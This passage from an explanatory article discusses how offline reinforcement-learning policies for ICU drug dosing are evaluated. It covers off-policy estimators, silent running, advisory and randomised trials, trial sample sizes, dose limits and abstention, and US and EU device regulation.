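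A second set of records can still be too small to support a conclusion. Lee, Chung and colleagues used 2,531 intensive-care admissions to train a policy for dosing a sedative, then tested it on 274 admissions from a hospital in another country (*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, 2024).

| Records | Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
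|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | FQE | −0.05 | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | not applicable |
| First hospital | Weighted importance sampling | 0.28 | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | 3.3 |
| Other country | FQE | −0.44 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | not applicable |
| Other country | Weighted importance sampling | −0.25 | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | 8.0 |

FQE favours the learned policy at both hospitals, but its estimates for the clinicians give reason to doubt that result. For the clinicians' own policy, reweighting should give the average return they achieved, which was 0.28 at the first hospital. FQE estimated −0.05, and that error of 0.33 is three quarters of the lead it gave the learned policy there.

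A test elsewhere also can't expose a bias that both hospitals share, such as confounding by severity.

### Deciding when to switch

In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (2024), Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor propose replacing an existing controller with a learned policy only when a lower confidence limit on the policy's value exceeds the controller's average return. To find the limit, they draw 2,000 resamples of the test records, estimate the policy's value on each, and take the 100th lowest estimate. The rule is meant to keep the risk of approving a worse policy near 5 percent. A policy that fails gets more training on more data.

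They tried the rule on Mountain Car, a simple simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each round supplied 300 new episodes, 20 for training and 280 for testing. BCQ and Double DQN both learned policies that beat the existing controller, but weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement. A doubly robust estimator and a simulator learned from the data did detect it, which led to the Double DQN policy's approval in the fourth round. A cautious rule can therefore leave a better policy unused if the estimator is poor.

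They then trained discrete BCQ on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and applied the rule 20 times during training. The lower limits from weighted importance sampling and the learned simulator never rose above the clinicians' value, but the doubly robust limit did. So the decision to switch depended on the estimator, and nobody could check which one was right.

All 20 of those tests also used the same patients, a weakness that Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge. If all 20 policies were exactly as good as the clinicians and the tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one policy passed. The tests weren't independent, so the real risk was lower, but it was probably well above 5 percent. Using new patients for every test would keep each limit valid, but the risk would still build up across the tests. Dividing the 5 percent among the 20 tests would prevent that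 buildup, but each policy would then have to pass on the fifth-lowest of the 2,000 estimates, which is much harder.

The sedative policy would pass this rule in the second country, where its lower limit of 0.01 is above the clinicians' −0.25. But the evidence is equivalent to only eight patients, and resampling can't produce a complication that none of the patients had. The rule therefore also needs a minimum effective sample size. Even then, a pass only justifies going on to the next step, because the lower limit accounts for chance but not for confounding.

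### Silent running

In silent running, the software reads live records and calculates doses that the clinicians on duty don't see. This can reveal faults that a cleaned research database hides, such as late laboratory results, wrong units or missing infusion rates. It also shows how often the policy disagrees with current doctors and whether its advice changes sharply from one time window to the next.

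The AI Clinician has reached this step. The Health Research Authority's summary of *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "shadow mode" in two UK National Health Service trusts, followed by a stage in which clinicians see the recommendations. Imperial College London's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers four intensive-care units and aims to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. Its outcome measures include usability, patients' measurements, the doses clinicians chose and human evaluators' judgements, but not survival. FindATrial's entry, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, lists an estimated enrolment of only 15.

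When a policy runs silently, we can't observe the outcomes of recommendations that doctors didn't follow. If the policy recommends a high dose, but the doctor gives a low one and the patient dies, the patient might have died on the high dose too. A long silent run produces newer records, but these still depend on the doctors' reasons for choosing each dose, so any unmeasured confounding remains.

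### Advice that clinicians can refuse

In the next step, the treating doctors see the recommendations but still make the decisions. According to Veeva's listing for *AI Clinician XP2*, the follow-up study was to run the system in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Such a study can show whether the advice arrives in time and whether doctors understand it. Their reasons for rejecting it are also useful, because a doctor who says "she looks much worse than her numbers" has identified a possible unmeasured confounder.

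A study without a comparison group provides little evidence of benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed an insulin-dosing system called RL-DITR in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). They used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside that model, with an extra supervised term to keep its doses close to the doctors'. On 40 past patients, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

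After further tests, including one in a working hospital system, 16 patients received insulin under the algorithm's guidance. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. People with poorly controlled diabetes would probably also improve under ordinary hospital care, so we can't credit the whole fall to the algorithm. No patient had severe low glucose or high glucose with ketosis, but 16 patients are too few to establish safety. Even if 17 percent of patients would suffer such an event, there would be a 5 percent chance of none in a group of 16.

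Doctors' right to refuse recommendations protects patients less if they rarely use it. In a later trial of another insulin system, doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9 percent. Most of that advice may well have been good, but an acceptance rate can't show whether doctors would have caught a plausible-looking mistake.

### The randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the policy's advice or to current care, so severity of illness tends to balance between the groups even if nobody records it. In the later insulin study, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses guided by the software or chosen by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4 percent of the time with the software and 73.6 percent with the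 endocrinologists, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the software counted as no worse than the specialists, but the trial didn't show that it was better.

The result also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Several of the researchers had worked on RL-DITR, but the trial paper describes the software only as an AI-based algorithm that uses health records.

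Ying and colleagues planned for only 142 patients because a glucose sensor provides a detailed measurement for everyone, and because the accepted loss of 6 points was half the expected standard deviation of 12. A trial with death as its outcome gets a single yes or no from each patient. The usual approximate formula for the number of patients in each arm, or group, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

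where p₁ and p₂ are the mortality rates in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a fall in mortality from 25 to 23 percent, a trial needs about 7,200 patients per arm. The total of 14,400 is not far short of the 17,083 patients in the AI Clinician's original data.

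| Mortality under current care | Mortality with the policy | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1,100 |
| 25% | 23% | 7,200 |
| 25% | 24% | 29,000 |
| 6% | 5% | 8,200 |
| 6% | 5.8% | 218,000 |

A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. If a policy would lower mortality by 2 percentage points but doctors reject half of its advice, the benefit might shrink to 1 point, and the trial would need 29,000 patients per arm instead of 7,200.

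The last two rows use the mortality figures of the two hypothetical policies compared earlier. The policy closer to clinicians' choices was easier to evaluate from old records, but its benefit is so small that no realistic trial could confirm it. Raising BCQ's τ or CQL's α keeps a policy closer to those choices, so it can also make the benefit too small to confirm in a realistic trial.

Doctors who see the policy's advice for one patient may also apply it to patients in the comparison arm, which makes the two arms more alike. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as many patients as one that randomises them individually.

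### What offline evidence can save

Each trial needs so many patients that it is worth choosing carefully which policy to test. Suppose one in ten candidate policies lowers mortality from 25 to 23 percent and the rest make no difference. With 80 percent power, researchers would run an average of 12.5 trials, with 180,000 patients in total, for every real improvement they detect.

Suppose offline evaluation passes 80 percent of the good policies and 20 percent of the useless ones. Among those that pass, 31 percent are good, so the average falls to about four trials and 58,500 patients per success, a reduction of more than 120,000 patients. But 69 percent of the policies that pass are still useless, so a hospital that skipped the trial would usually adopt a useless policy. And if confounding lets useless policies pass as often as good ones, screening doesn't reduce the number of trials or patients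 needed.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures something that changes quickly, such as blood pressure or glucose. This works best when doctors know that the measurement reflects patients' long-term health. They don't know this for vasopressors, since raising blood pressure doesn't always improve survival.

### Dose limits and abstention

A policy can also have safeguards that don't depend on its Q-values. Yuan, Wang and colleagues combine two such safeguards with CQL in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (2026), a retrospective study of sedation in burn patients aged 65 or over. Their main dataset has 614 anaesthesia episodes. One safeguard caps recommended doses at 100 µg per kg per minute for propofol and 20 for ketamine, and limits how fast each dose can change. The other withholds the recommendation when confidence is low.

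| Share of recommendations | Behaviour clone | CQL without dose limits | CQL with both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a dose limit | not reported | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe by the study's definition | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |

CQL with dose limits had no breaches because every dose was cut back to the limit. Yuan and colleagues credit CQL's penalty instead, but both versions of CQL trained with that penalty, and the version without limits made more unsafe recommendations than the behaviour clone.

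Even with both safeguards, 2.1 percent of recommendations were unsafe. A dose below the general maximum can still be too high for a frail patient whose blood pressure is falling. Some limits also have little effect. The policy could change propofol by at most 15 µg per kg per minute at a time, so if it makes one decision every five minutes, the limit of 20 on such changes never applies.

The system abstained in 7.3 percent of decisions. It calculates a confidence score out of 5 from the uncertainty of its inflammation forecast, the number of recent measurements and the disagreement among several Q-value estimates. Below 2.5, it recommends no dose and lists the missing measurements for the clinician. The score mostly detects gaps in the current patient's data. A patient with complete measurements could still get advice based on very few similar cases if the Q-value estimates agreed. A count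 threshold like SPIBB's would address the shortage of similar cases more directly.

The abstention rate also doesn't show whether the withheld doses would have been worse than the others. To find out, researchers could log the withheld doses during silent running and ask independent doctors to rate them alongside doses from confident decisions. The study's clinical gains are also untested, because they were measured by running the policies in a model learned from the records. In that model, time in the target blood-pressure range rose from 62.3 percent under the clone to 71.8 percent under the full system.

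Abstention also helps with evaluation. When the policy leaves a decision to the clinician, the importance ratio for that window is 1, so the patient stays in the estimate. If a policy would agree with clinicians in 80 percent of windows, about 180 of 10,000 patients remain after 18 windows. If it abstains at random in half of the windows, the match rate rises to 90 percent and about 1,500 patients remain, but the policy has half as many chances to improve care.

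### Stopping a trial early

A trial needs rules for stopping if patients come to harm. An independent committee usually reviews the results at set points, using stopping boundaries fixed in advance. Without these boundaries, testing the data five times at the usual 5 percent level would give about a 14 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. Committees therefore often require very strong evidence to stop early for benefit, but may accept weaker evidence to stop for harm.

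Early stopping protects patients mainly against large harms. Suppose the committee reviews the results after 1,000 patients per arm and stops the trial if mortality is significantly higher with the policy at the usual 5 percent level. If the policy raises mortality from 25 to 30 percent, the trial has about a 71 percent chance of being stopped. If it raises mortality from 25 to 27 percent, the chance is only about 17 percent. Dose limits and abstention therefore have to be in place from the first patient.

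The comparison arm should receive the care that doctors give now. A policy trained on MIMIC-III might beat the average treatment of 2001 to 2012 and still do worse than current practice.

### No prospective test of BCQ or CQL

None of these prospective studies tests BCQ or CQL. RL-DITR trains its policy inside a model of patients, the AI Clinician learned from a table of 750 states, and the algorithm in the randomised insulin trial isn't identified as reinforcement learning. Other trials may exist, particularly for vasopressors alone or for mechanical ventilation. The insulin results show that hospitals can test dosing software step by step, but those results don't apply to a BCQ or CQL policy for septic shock, where patients are sicker and the effect of a dose is harder to see.

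### US and EU rules

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, one condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A Q-network that turns 128 numbers into a vasopressor dose would have difficulty meeting this condition, especially when the doctor has only minutes to decide. Software that isn't exempt can fall under the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, which become stricter as the risk rises.

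Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III, the strictest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Dosing software for septic shock would probably belong in class III. An outside body must assess devices in all three classes before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act also treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk, with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight that take effect in stages.

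Retraining complicates approval under either system, because a BCQ or CQL policy trained on newer records may recommend different doses from the one regulators assessed. US law lets a manufacturer get advance approval of a plan for specified changes. For a treatment policy, such a plan would have to state which of the earlier tests each retrained version must pass again.
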